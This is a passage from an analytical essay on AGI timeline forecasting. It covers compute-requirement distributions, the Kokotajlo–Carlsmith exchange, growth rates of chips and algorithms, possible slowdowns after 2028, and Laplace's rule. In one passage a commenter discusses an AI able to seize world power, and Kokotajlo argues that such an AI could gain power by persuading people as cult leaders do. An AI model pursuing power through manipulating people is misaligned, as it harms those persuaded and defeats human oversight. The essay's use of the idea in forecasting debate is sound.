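The distribution that Kokotajlo found silly, with 80% by +12 and 20% by +6, fits a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.6 orders of magnitude. The curve is smooth and has no cliff between +11 and +13, since it makes +11 only about 1.6 times as likely as +13. If the distribution is flawed, the flaw is overconfidence. Someone who holds it gives two-to-one odds that their central estimate of the compute requirement is right to within a factor of about 4,000 either way. That may well be too confident for a quantity whose candidate values span twenty orders of magnitude or more. But a forecaster could have reasons for such confidence, and we can't tell that those reasons are bad by looking at the curve.

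Kokotajlo wasn't consistent about the minimum either. In the exchange with Carlsmith, he wanted someone with 80% by +12 to have at least 40% by +6, which requires a standard deviation of about six orders of magnitude, or an even spread over fifteen. In another discussion he suggested at least 50% by +9 and perhaps 25% by +6, only five points above the figure he had called silly. The table supports the weaker demand better. A standard deviation of 2 puts almost no probability by +6, and it is hard to see how anyone could know the requirement that precisely. Standard deviations between 3 and 6 put 12% to 39% by +6, and assuming a smooth distribution doesn't determine which value in that range is right.

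Carlsmith's numbers, 65% and 25%, fit a standard deviation of about six, so he wasn't claiming to know more than Kokotajlo did. His median is slightly below +10. Kokotajlo guessed +10, entered it into a public simulator of AI progress, and concluded that Carlsmith's answers implied an even chance of a "singularity" by about 2033. Carlsmith had given 20% for 2030. The dates are close, and most of the difference between the probabilities comes from the simulator's assumptions about the years in between.

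### What +12 shows about +3

Three researchers who reviewed the essay first read it as assuming that developers would soon have twelve more orders of magnitude of compute, and they found no defence of this assumption. Kokotajlo replied that he didn't believe it. He was using what would happen with that much compute as evidence about the smaller scale-up he did expect.

One reviewer still didn't see why an explanation of how to make something for a trillion dollars should make anyone more confident that it can be made for a million. Kokotajlo compared the case to guessing how much steel a new bridge will need. A person who knows nothing about bridges might consider anything from 100 tons to a billion. On learning that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, they should rule out the largest amounts and raise the probability of every remaining amount in proportion, including 100 tons.

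Kokotajlo admitted that his choice of example was a little suspicious. If six orders of magnitude had been enough to make the case, he would presumably have written about six. The essay's figures support this, since none of the five projects could run as described on 10²⁹ FLOP. That is a tenth of what OmegaStar needs to master a single game. It is enough for only 10,000 simulated brain-years in Neuromorph instead of ten billion, and Crystal Nights would have to be a trillion times more efficient than nature. He asked critics whether a smaller OmegaStar was really much less likely to work, or whether the reasons for and against it were about the same. The question was fair, but answering it requires a separate judgement about +6, which the original thought experiment doesn't supply.

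A commenter then explained why scaling up in proportion, as in the bridge example, can go wrong. In a game with two fair coins, a player scores 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the player scores 2 if the second coin lands heads and 3 if it lands tails. The three scores start with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. If somebody then looks at the second coin and reports heads, a score of 3 is impossible. Scaling up the other two gives 67% for a score of 1 and 33% for a score of 2. But the report doesn't change the odds on the first coin, so all of the probability from 3 should go to 2, which makes each score 50% likely.

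The same thing can happen with compute. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that researchers find some unexpected trick, in which case +3 is enough. If they don't, the requirement depends on whether the methods of 2020 keep improving with scale. The forecaster puts 60% on this and expects the methods to succeed somewhere between +4 and +12 if it happens. Otherwise the requirement lies above +12. The forecaster then reads Kokotajlo's essay and becomes certain that the methods do keep improving.

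| Compute requirement | Before | Scaled up in proportion | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to +3 | 20% | 29% | 20% |
| +4 to +12 | 48% | 71% | 80% |
| Above +12 | 32% | 0% | 0% |

The essay has told this forecaster nothing about unexpected tricks, so the first row stays where it was. In general, the new probability of each requirement is proportional to

old probability × chance of the evidence if that requirement is the true one.

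Scaling up in proportion is correct only when the second factor is the same for every remaining requirement. Here it is 60% in the first row and 100% in the second. The bridge example avoids this problem because the person knows nothing about bridges, so has no reason to think the record is more informative about some amounts of steel than others.

Kokotajlo described the structure in much the same terms, with one unknown for new ideas and another for the scaling of current methods. He accepted that an essay about the second might not bear on the first. But he denied that current methods would need at least +7 to succeed. They might succeed at +2 or +5, in which case evidence that they scale also raises the probability at the low end.

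He also thought the low end should gain more than its share, because an argument that +12 is enough works almost as well for +11, and only slightly less well for +10. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore move some probability from +11 and +10, as well as from everything above +12, to lower values.

The commenter agreed about the slope but still expected the lowest amounts to gain less. About four-fifths of the commenter's probability for requirements below +4 came from surprising combinations of methods, and the rest from straightforward scaling. If the 20% in the first row of the table splits this way, learning that current methods scale raises it to 22%, whereas a proportional increase would raise it to 29%. The commenter was confident only that the right answer lay between no change and a proportional increase, and no one in the discussion gave an argument for a particular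 point in that range.

The reviewer with the trillion-dollar example had meanwhile defended the cliff itself, arguing that if all five projects fail with 10³⁵ FLOP, something other than compute is probably missing, and ten times more compute is unlikely to help. On this view, +13 should get much less probability than +11, which answers the question that Kokotajlo thought unanswerable. But this gives little support to a late peak, because a forecaster who accepts the cliff can still spread the probability evenly below it, which puts half of it below +6. Favouring +7 to +12 over +1 to +6 requires some reason to think that the smaller amounts will fail.

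### An even bet between two bounds

The same dispute arose over a more extreme bound, the amount of computation performed by evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, criticized forecasts based on biology in a published dialogue. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's estimates as "bounding" rather than "pinpointing" the arrival of transformative AI.

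Cotra's report already contained the idea of a bound. She estimated the cost of one route to transformative AI, training very large models. She reasoned that by the time somebody could afford that route, somebody might well have succeeded by it or by a cheaper one, so her probabilities should be too low if anything. She still treated them as central estimates because other errors biased them upward. For example, in the first few years developers might have enough compute but lack the right data or the time to test their systems.

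Yudkowsky objected that a method requiring a lot of compute sets an upper limit on the compute needed for AGI only if the method would produce AGI. He thought a network like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would probably stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to the GPT design would probably work, given vast amounts of compute and decades of further invention. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but developers have also changed how they train them, most importantly by adding a large stage of reinforcement learning. This progress is therefore a better test of Karnofsky's claim than of Yudkowsky's, which was about an unmodified network.

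Even a sound upper bound does not determine how probability is distributed below it. When Karnofsky wrote, his median estimate for transformative AI was forty years away, but he knew several people who had read the same report and estimated fifteen years or less.

In the comments under his reply, one reader questioned whether the amount of computation evolution used was informative. The discussion used a figure of 10⁴³ operations, a hundred times the one in Cotra's evolution anchor. The reader asked whether the argument would change if the figure were 10⁶⁰, and another commenter answered that it would. If there are twenty orders of magnitude between current compute and the upper limit, a typical order gets 5% of the probability, but if there are forty, it gets 2.5%.

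The first reader found this hard to believe and asked whether the rule was meant to hold in general. The second commenter said it was. If a person knows only that 10⁴³ operations are enough for some task and 10²³ are not, they should give 10³³ a 50% chance of being enough. By the same rule, the requirement has a 4/20, or 20%, chance of falling within the next four orders of magnitude. The commenter added that nobody should rely on this consideration alone, but thought 20% was still better than the estimates most communities of forecasters were giving.

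The rule is the log-uniform distribution again, and its result depends on the choice of scale. Spreading the probability evenly over the number of operations itself would put the halfway point at 5 × 10⁴² and give 10³³ almost no chance of being enough. The commenter acknowledged that the logarithmic scale also has limits. If the exponents of the two numbers themselves differed by many orders of magnitude, the commenter would take the halfway point on a logarithmic scale of the exponents. Between 10²³ and 10⁴³, this change makes little difference, moving the halfway point from 10³³ to about 10³¹.

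The sceptical reader's main objection was about methods. Simulated evolution might need 10⁴³ operations, but with 10²⁷ it would produce nothing of interest, so a few more orders of magnitude wouldn't give it a 20% chance of producing AGI. Neural networks might well achieve something with that extra compute. But they are a different method, and their improvement could level off for good at any point, however much compute evolution needs. Programmers often make an algorithm ten times faster, but a speedup of ten billion usually comes from a new kind of algorithm, and the compute the old one needed is no guide to how much the new one needs.

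The second commenter's experience with algorithms was different. In problems about networks and scheduling-like constraints, for example, cutting 10⁴⁰ steps to 10³⁰ seemed routine. The faster method often resembled the slower one, and even when it didn't, the running time of one was a useful hint about the other. A very slow method also shows that a problem can be solved at all. Neither commenter gave a count of cases, and the second conceded having far less data about machine learning than about traditional algorithms.

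The compute requirement isn't tied to one method, so if simulated evolution would work with 10⁴³ operations, the requirement can't be higher than that, however differently neural networks behave. But this bound sets only the top of the range, and the sceptic was right that it may give no information about where in the range a different method would succeed.

Suppose two forecasters both start from 10²³. The first spreads the probability evenly up to the compute needed to simulate evolution. The second gives neural networks a 40% chance of succeeding within the next eight orders of magnitude, spreads that 40% evenly, and puts the other 60% on simulated evolution at the top of the range. If simulating evolution takes 10⁴³, both give 25% to the next five orders. If it turns out to take 10⁶⁰, the first forecaster has to lower that to 14%, while the second stays at 25%. Such a revision is a real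 possibility, because Cotra's evolution figure covers only the computation in animals' nervous systems. It leaves out the compute needed to simulate their environment, which might add many orders of magnitude.

The sceptic also complained that 10⁴³ operations were too remote to matter. A computer using the Sun's whole output might need about a hundred days to perform them, and few people wonder whether AGI will arrive before such a machine. Another commenter replied with a hypothetical case in which all nations permanently ban AI experiments using more than ten times today's compute, and somebody then proves that a hundred times would be enough for human-level AI. Nobody will ever run the larger experiment, but people should still expect AI sooner than they did before the proof, because further research may make ten times enough. The sceptic agreed but thought the two cases were not comparable,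 because researchers cut compute requirements tenfold all the time. The example therefore supports the commenter's argument much better for a bound one order of magnitude away than for one sixteen orders away.

### Reasons for expecting a large requirement

Some arguments support putting most of the probability on large amounts of compute. One reader of the +12 essay thought that Kokotajlo had estimated OmegaStar's compute requirements for the wrong task. The reader had in mind an AI that could seize power over the world, which is a higher threshold than transformative AI. A StarCraft match takes thousands of actions, whereas a plan to win a war might take billions, with far more to see and hear at each step. Each difference adds a few orders of magnitude to the compute required, and together they bring the total back towards Cotra's estimate. Her long-horizon anchor is based on the same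 reasoning.

Kokotajlo gave three answers. He expected a system that had practised on thousands of games to learn long-range planning largely as a by-product. He thought it would not need to control robots, so it could do without much of the extra sensory detail. He also thought an AI could gain power as politicians and cult leaders do, by persuading people, which takes fewer steps than fighting. The reader thought the last two answers were mainly what shortened the timeline. They reduce what the system has to be able to do, but barely address how much compute it takes to learn to plan over billions of steps.

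This kind of argument can justify a late peak because it gives a reason why particular smaller amounts of compute should fail. Its strength depends on facts about training that nobody had in 2021, especially how far skill at short tasks carries over to long ones. Someone with no view on these questions has no reason to make the curve rise between +1 and +12.

A late peak also has different implications now that Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, has reached +3.7 on Kokotajlo's scale. For three distributions from the debate, the table excludes the compute levels that developers have already passed without achieving AGI and shows the share of the remaining probability that lies in the next five orders of magnitude. The last column assumes that better algorithms since 2020 have added three more orders of magnitude of effective compute, a round figure for illustration.

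| Distribution in 2020 terms | Next five orders, counting physical compute only | Next five orders, with the gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over 15 orders (40% by +6, 80% by +12) | 44% | 60% |
| Bell curve with a late peak (20% by +6, 80% by +12) | 43% | 70% |
| Bell curve fitted to Carlsmith's answers (25% by +6, 65% by +12) | 35% | 48% |

In 2021, the even spread gave twice as much probability to the first six orders of magnitude as the late peak did. For the next five orders of magnitude from today's frontier, the two give almost equal probability, and the late peak gives more once algorithmic gains are included. This is because frontier compute has grown closer to the peak, so the probability that a cautious forecaster had placed out of reach now falls within the next few orders of magnitude.

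To get a low probability today, a forecaster has to move the peak of the distribution. A bell curve with the same standard deviation of 3.6, centred on Cotra's figure for evolution at +18, puts less than 1% on the next five orders of magnitude, or 4% with the gain from algorithms. But it also puts only 5% on +12 or below. A forecaster who adopts it is nearly certain that all five of Kokotajlo's projects would have failed with 10³⁵ FLOP, and that certainty can't come from ignorance about the compute requirement.

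## How fast compute grows and what a slowdown does

Most of the examples so far have compute growing at a steady rate for ten years. Many forecasters who accept the argument from broad uncertainty expect growth to drop sharply around 2029. If probability is spread evenly over 14 orders of magnitude of compute, such a drop would roughly halve the chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

### Training runs and chip sales

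Epoch AI reports that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Measured from 2010, growth was a little slower, at 4.1-fold (0.61 orders of magnitude) a year for the most notable AI models, according to the 2025 paper *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

The fivefold rate mostly applies to the years before 2026. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and at that rate a developer should have completed a training run about ten times larger than Grok 4's by the end of 2026, but none has announced one. Josh You, in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), notes that data on the leading companies' models has been scarce since early 2025, so developers may have completed larger runs without announcing them. Growth may also have slowed. Benjamin Todd, in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026),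 thinks pretraining has grown more slowly because developers found better uses for their compute.

Chip sales have grown more slowly than training runs. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year (0.40 orders of magnitude) since 2024, down from roughly sixfold (0.78 orders) in 2023. They saw signs of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's accounts include its next generation of chips. According to Epoch AI, the total stock of AI computing capacity, which includes chips from earlier years, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

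The argument depends on how fast the compute used in the largest single training run grows, because AGI comes within reach when one developer can train a large enough model. Chip supply limits how long that growth can last. A developer can increase its training compute faster than the world's chip supply grows for a while, by using a larger share of the chips or training for longer, but it can't keep increasing either indefinitely.

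OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled that year. As an illustration, You supposes that Anthropic and OpenAI together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and keep growing this much faster than the world's stock. Their share would then double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI found that training runs had lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months probably make no economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027.

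By a rough calculation, these two sources could add at most 2.6 orders of magnitude over Grok 4. At the end of 2025 the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. If all of them worked on a single run for nine months, at 40% of their nominal 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. No developer will get every AI chip in the world, so the real limit is lower, and physical compute can grow past it only with more or better chips.

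### Algorithmic gains and how to count them

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ far more than estimates of hardware growth. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score has fallen fivefold to tenfold a year. The paper then looks only at openly available models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divides out the falling price of hardware. It attributes the remaining decline of about threefold a year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude, to better algorithms.

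That figure comes from the cost of running models, but the argument concerns the cost of training them. For training, Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates only 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and model size are held fixed. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability may fall 60-fold a year.

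| Quantity | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| Largest language-model training runs, since 2020 | 5× | 0.70 |
| AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 0.40 |
| Total stock of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3× | 0.52 |
| Algorithms, Gundlach | 1.6× | 0.20 |
| Algorithms, *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 0.48 |
| Algorithms, Ho's best guess | 10× | 1.00 |
| Algorithms, MIRI | about 60× | 1.76 |

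Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. Ho thinks that much of the measured progress comes from better training data, including data that larger models generate for smaller ones. Better data helps developers match existing models cheaply, but it helps less with surpassing them. MIRI's rate is therefore a poor guide to how fast the most capable models improve.

Some of the gain in algorithmic efficiency also depends on scale. In experiments that Ho describes, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. When developers scale up such a design, measured efficiency rises even without new inventions. Slower growth in physical compute would then slow algorithmic progress too, so a forecaster can't safely assume that better algorithms will make up for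 it.

Whether to add algorithmic gains to compute growth depends on how the compute requirement is defined. Suppose AGI would take 10³⁸ FLOP with 2026 methods, which is 11.3 orders of magnitude more than Grok 4's training compute. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year for ten years, each gains 4.8 orders of magnitude, and developers in 2036 are still 1.8 orders short.

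The forecaster could instead ask how much physical compute AGI will take with the methods of 2036. By then, better algorithms have lowered the requirement to about 10³³ FLOP, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude above Grok 4. Physical compute grows by 4.8 orders, and the shortfall is again 1.8. The error is to start from the 6.5 orders and apply all 9.5 orders of growth in effective compute, which counts the better algorithms twice. Compute then seems to exceed the requirement by three orders. People can easily make this error without noticing, because someone who guesses how much computation AGI "will take" may well be picturing a future system, with whatever inventions it turns out to need.

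### Why growth may slow after 2028

Aschenbrenner made the case for a slowdown in 2024, in an addendum to *From GPT-4 to AGI* headed "It's this decade or bust". He thought most of the current growth came from gains that developers can make only once. They had gone from spending a million dollars on a model to planning computing clusters that would cost $100 billion or more. He thought that was close to the most that companies and the economy could pay, and that budgets could then grow only about as fast as the economy, at around 2% a year. Chip designers had made large gains by specialising chips for AI and using less precise numbers, but a chip built only for AI can't be specialised much further. He was least sure about algorithms, though he expected progress to slow once most of the talented people were working on them.

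Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, while their cost grew 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov found the first figure just about plausible, but the second plausible only if AI had become far more capable. Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, or about 1.4-fold a year. It would then take another 22 years to repeat the 2,000-fold growth he expected between 2022 and 2028.

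By You's estimate, investment in AI chips and data centres is close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. You calculates that once the leading developers have taken up most of the world's spare AI compute, fourfold growth would require total investment to more than double every year, even with chips getting cheaper. He thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

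Todd considers chip manufacturing a bigger problem than spending. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all of the leading AI chips. Production could grow quickly because TSMC had been using its most advanced lines mainly for mobile phone chips and could switch them to AI chips. AI chips now take up about half of that capacity, so after one more doubling, growth will depend on how fast TSMC can build new factories.

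New factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. Todd thinks that with ASML working at full capacity, the world's chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If each chip also improved by 30% a year, computing power would grow about 1.5-fold annually, compared with threefold now. A commenter on Nesov's essay reached a similar growth rate, 1.56-fold, from 30% more chips and 20% better ones. Other parts of the supply chain can also limit production. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that combines it with the processor.

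Electricity may also become a constraint. At current sales, AI chips will use 4% or more of American electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take 40% or more. Todd points out that the country has expanded its power supply on this scale before, but building the plants takes years, and regulation or a shortage of skilled workers could delay them.

### Ways around the limits

None of these limits is fixed, and according to Epoch AI's summary, current trends appear set to continue through 2030. Todd thinks developers might overcome the limits mainly because they could have far more money to spend. The revenue of frontier AI companies is now around $100 billion a year and has more than tripled annually for over four years. If that growth continues, revenue will reach roughly $10 trillion around 2030. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two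 or three times as much for it. TSMC has spent just $150 billion on factories and equipment in the last five years, and its customers could finance far more if they had trillions in revenue.

Algorithmic progress gets harder as researchers make the easier discoveries, so steady progress requires an ever larger workforce. Todd expects this to become a serious constraint in the early 2030s unless AI can replace some researchers by then. If it can, progress could continue or even accelerate.

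Most of these ways to avoid a slowdown require AI to be extremely valuable already. AI may earn too little to pay for continued fast growth if the compute requirement is far away, and is more likely to earn enough in time if it is close. The probability of fast growth therefore depends on how far away the requirement is, and a forecaster should estimate it for the cases where fast growth would determine whether the requirement is met soon.

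### The effect on the ten-year probability

Threefold growth is 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, and 1.5-fold growth is 0.18. If compute triples every year until the end of 2036, it gains 4.8 orders. If it triples for two years and then grows 1.5-fold for eight, it gains

2 × 0.48 + 8 × 0.18 ≈ 2.4.

With 14 orders of magnitude left and probability spread evenly across them, the chance of AGI within the ten years falls from 34% to 17%. The first four rows of the table include only growth in physical compute, so they apply when the compute requirement is already based on future methods. The last three also include threefold algorithmic progress each year, so they apply when the requirement is based on 2026 methods.

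| Growth from the end of 2026 to the end of 2036 | Orders of magnitude gained | Chance of AGI, with 14 left |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 3× a year throughout | 4.8 | 34% |
| 3× for two years, then 1.5× | 2.4 | 17% |
| 3× for two years, then 1.4× (Nesov's later rate) | 2.1 | 15% |
| 3× for four years, then 1.5× | 3.0 | 21% |
| Compute and algorithms each 3× throughout | 9.5 | 68% |
| Compute slows after two years, algorithms do not | 7.1 | 51% |
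| Both slow to a third of their pace after two years | 4.5 | 32% |

The last row uses Todd's guess that if growth in compute and the research workforce both slow dramatically, two years of progress will take five to seven years. The slowdown again roughly halves the probability, from 68% to 32%. The upper and lower parts of the table show different forecasts. If 14 orders of magnitude remain with 2026 methods, fewer will remain with 2036 methods.

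These figures start from Grok 4's training compute, which may be too low a starting point. Two years of threefold annual growth from there gives about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2028. Todd's projection for about that time is 2 × 10²⁸, and Nesov's is 5 × 10²⁸. If growth then falls to 1.5-fold a year, the 17% becomes 21% with Todd's projection or 24% with Nesov's. Either increase is larger than the difference between using 1.4 and 1.5 as the later growth rate.

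Possible ways around the limits also raise the 17%. Continued fast growth matters only if the requirement is between 2.4 and 4.8 orders of magnitude away, which also has a 17% chance. A forecaster who gives fast growth a 20% chance regardless of the requirement should add a fifth of this second 17%, for a total of 20%. But if the requirement is in that range, AI close to AGI might be valuable enough to raise the chance of fast growth to 50%, which would make the total 25%.

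### A peak in the annual probability

Todd uses the slowdown to reject the common assumption that AGI is about equally likely to arrive in each five-year period. He thinks it is most likely to arrive while the compute and labour going into AI are growing fastest. His conclusion follows if the probability is spread evenly over orders of magnitude of compute, because the probability per year is then the probability per order of magnitude multiplied by the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year.

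With 14 orders of magnitude left, the annual probability is 3.4% in 2027 and 3.5% in 2028, then falls to 1.3% in 2029, when compute growth slows. Later growth of 0.18 orders of magnitude a year would be slightly slower than the 0.2 that Sevilla and colleagues measured for the decades before 2010, so the fast growth since 2010 would be a temporary period between two slower ones.

After the drop, the annual probability slowly rises again, to 1.5% by 2036, as it does under steady growth. It keeps falling only if growth keeps slowing or the forecaster becomes more doubtful that compute is what's missing. In practice the drop would be less abrupt, because developers need time to learn how to use larger systems and can keep finding better algorithms with the computers they have. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* therefore expected a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 to become obvious in AI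 progress only around 2031 or 2032. Todd places the decisive period between 2028 and 2032.

A forecast can have such a peak even if nearby amounts of compute are no more likely to be enough for AGI than distant ones. A forecaster might put 30% on the next two orders of magnitude, 50% on the three after that and 20% on everything beyond. Each of the first two orders then gets 15%, and each of the next three gets about 17%. If compute grows threefold a year, developers cross the first two in about four years, which gives about 7 percentage points a year. If growth then slows to 1.5-fold a year, the next three take about 17 years, which gives about 3 points a year.

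Todd very roughly estimates a 40% chance that AI with transformative effects arrives in the next few years, a 30% chance that it arrives more slowly but before 2036, and a 30% chance of everything else, including a wait of decades. He assumes no major pause in AI development and says each number can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. If the first period ends with 2029, the probability averages 13 points a year until then and 5 points a year from 2030 to 2035. Part of that fall occurs because less probability is left. The chance of arrival in a given year, if it hasn't already happened, falls from about 16% to 11%.

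His total of 70% before 2036 is far above what an even spread over 14 orders of magnitude gives on the slow path. Most of the difference comes from evidence about AI. He extrapolates trends in the length of tasks that models can complete and in the revenue they earn, and from both he expects very capable systems around 2030. The growth of compute explains why he expects the chances to fall later, but it doesn't by itself produce the 40%.

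### A forecast of less than one per cent

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) included slow hardware growth in a much more sceptical forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps, and got 0.4%. Their threshold was far higher than AGI, since they required AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work with robots, for less than $25 an hour and on a large scale.

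They gave the lowest probability, 16%, to the running cost falling that far. They estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that matching one with 2023 chips would therefore cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. The cost had to fall by at least five orders of magnitude. They expected better hardware to provide one or two of these within 15 years, since performance per dollar had been growing by about 27% a year. The rest would have to come from AGI needing much less computation than a brain.

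Hardware has so far improved faster than this assumption implies. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which makes a 3.3-fold gain in three years instead of 2.1-fold. At that rate, the gain over 15 years would be about 400-fold, four times the top of the range. If growth now falls back to 27%, the total will be about 58-fold, which is within the range. Cheaper chips have also not always made computing cheaper. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 because demand had outrun supply, according to You.

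Running costs have fallen much faster on the software side. *The Price of Progress* reports a drop of fivefold to tenfold a year, which comes to at least two orders of magnitude in three years. But this is the price of abilities that models already have, and nobody can yet measure how the running cost of AGI is changing.

Raising the probability of this step from 16% to 100% would increase the overall forecast from 0.4% to only 2.5%, because the steps involving robots, factories, and the avoidance of war and regulation each reduce it further. Most of these steps have little to do with whether a developer can train AGI.

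Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that training a human-equivalent system might take between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ FLOP. If physical compute triples every year from Grok 4's level at the end of 2026, it passes the lower figure in late 2033. If growth slows to 1.5-fold a year from 2029, it passes the lower figure in 2042, less than a year before their deadline, and the upper figure around 2070.

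## The case for spreading ignorance over calendar time

A forecaster can avoid the dispute over chips and budgets by spreading probability over calendar time instead of compute. Someone who gives each of the next ten decades an equal share puts 10% on AGI by the end of 2036, while someone who spreads probability evenly over 14 orders of magnitude of compute, and expects compute to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, puts 36% on it. Both forecasters claim no particular knowledge and divide their probability evenly.

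### Why an even spread depends on the scale

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated the problem with an imaginary factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres. A person who spreads probability evenly over edge lengths gives a 50% chance that the next cube has an edge of 1 centimetre or less. But such a cube has faces of at most 1 square centimetre out of a possible 4, so a person who spreads probability evenly over face areas says 25%. Its volume is at most 1 cubic centimetre out of a possible 8, so a person who spreads probability evenly over volumes says 12.5%. All three know the same facts about the factory and follow the same rule, which philosophers call the principle of indifference. It assigns equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to tell apart. Their answers differ because the principle gives a number only after someone chooses which quantity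 to apply it to.

The answers conflict because equal steps in edge length produce unequal steps in volume. Going from 0 to 1 centimetre adds 1 cubic centimetre, and going from 1 to 2 adds 7. The conflict disappears on a logarithmic scale. If the smallest possible edge is 0.02 centimetres, an even spread over orders of magnitude of edge length gives an 85% chance of 1 centimetre or less. An even spread over orders of magnitude of volume also gives 85%, because a tenfold longer edge always means a thousandfold larger volume. Even spreads over two quantities agree whenever equal steps in one always correspond to equal steps in the other.

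### When years and orders of magnitude agree

Years and orders of magnitude of compute pass this test for as long as compute grows at a constant exponential rate. If frontier compute gains r orders of magnitude a year, it takes W/r years to cross W of them, and

rT / W = T / (W/r).

The left side is the share of the orders of magnitude that developers cross in T years, and the right side is T as a share of the total years. If developers cross half an order of magnitude a year, spreading probability evenly over 14 orders is the same as spreading it evenly over the 28 years to the end of 2054. The 36% is both five orders out of 14 and ten years out of 28.

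So the forecasters who say 10% and 36% disagree about where the range ends. A hundred years of growth at half an order of magnitude a year would take training runs to about 10⁷⁷ FLOP, while Cotra's estimate for rerunning evolution is 10⁴¹. Anyone who thinks rerunning evolution would produce AGI needs another reason to keep the hundred years. Slower growth would be enough. At 1.4-fold a year, the rate Nesov expects once budgets stop growing, compute would take 96 years to grow by 14 orders of magnitude, and the two forecasters would agree almost exactly.

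Simulating evolution gives a rough candidate for the top of the compute range, but it is hard to think of a comparable upper limit for the number of years until AGI. No fact about technology suggests that AGI must arrive by 2126 rather than by 2060 or 2500, and people who spread their probability over a century seem to choose that span mostly because it is a round number.

The two views also give different forecasts when compute growth changes speed, as it did around 2010. Frontier compute was then about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or 26.7 orders of magnitude short of Cotra's figure for evolution. It had been growing by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, and at that rate it would have needed 158 years to reach that figure. A forecaster in 2010 who spread probability evenly over those orders of magnitude would have given AGI a 6% chance of arriving in the next ten years, as would one who spread it evenly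 over those 158 years.

Compute growth then became roughly four times as fast. At the new rate, compute would cross the range in about 40 years, so a forecaster who thinks in orders of magnitude must raise the probability from 6% to 25%. A forecaster who thinks in years leaves it at 6%, because on a pure calendar view faster compute growth isn't evidence about AGI.

A slowdown has the opposite effect. If compute growth falls to 1.5-fold a year in 2029, an even spread over 14 orders of magnitude gives AGI a 1.3% chance of arriving that year. A forecaster who had spread the probability evenly over the 28 years to 2054 would still divide it equally among the remaining years, giving 2029 a 3.8% chance. The calendar view therefore isn't always the more cautious one. Todd rejects equal chances for each five-year period, which raises his forecast for the next few years but also lowers it for the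 late 2030s.

### Laplace's rule

Both forecasters still have to say where their range ends. A rule from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace avoids this by using only the record of past failures. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) gives the rule in its usual form, in which the next case will have some feature with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) if all n cases observed so far have had it. The formula assumes that every case has the same unknown chance of having the feature, and that before the first case is observed, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

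Researchers usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Seventy years have passed without AGI, so the chance of another year without it is 71/72. For ten more years, the chance is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81,

because the top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the one before. This leaves 10/81, or about 12%, for AGI by the end of 2036.

The same rule can be applied by counting each order of magnitude of compute as a trial. The largest calculations have grown by about 25 orders of magnitude since they took only a few dozen operations. If all 25 were failures, the chance that one of the next five succeeds is 5/31, or about 16%. Starting from the 3 × 10⁴ FLOP of 1952 leaves 22 failures and gives 18%, so the starting point matters little.

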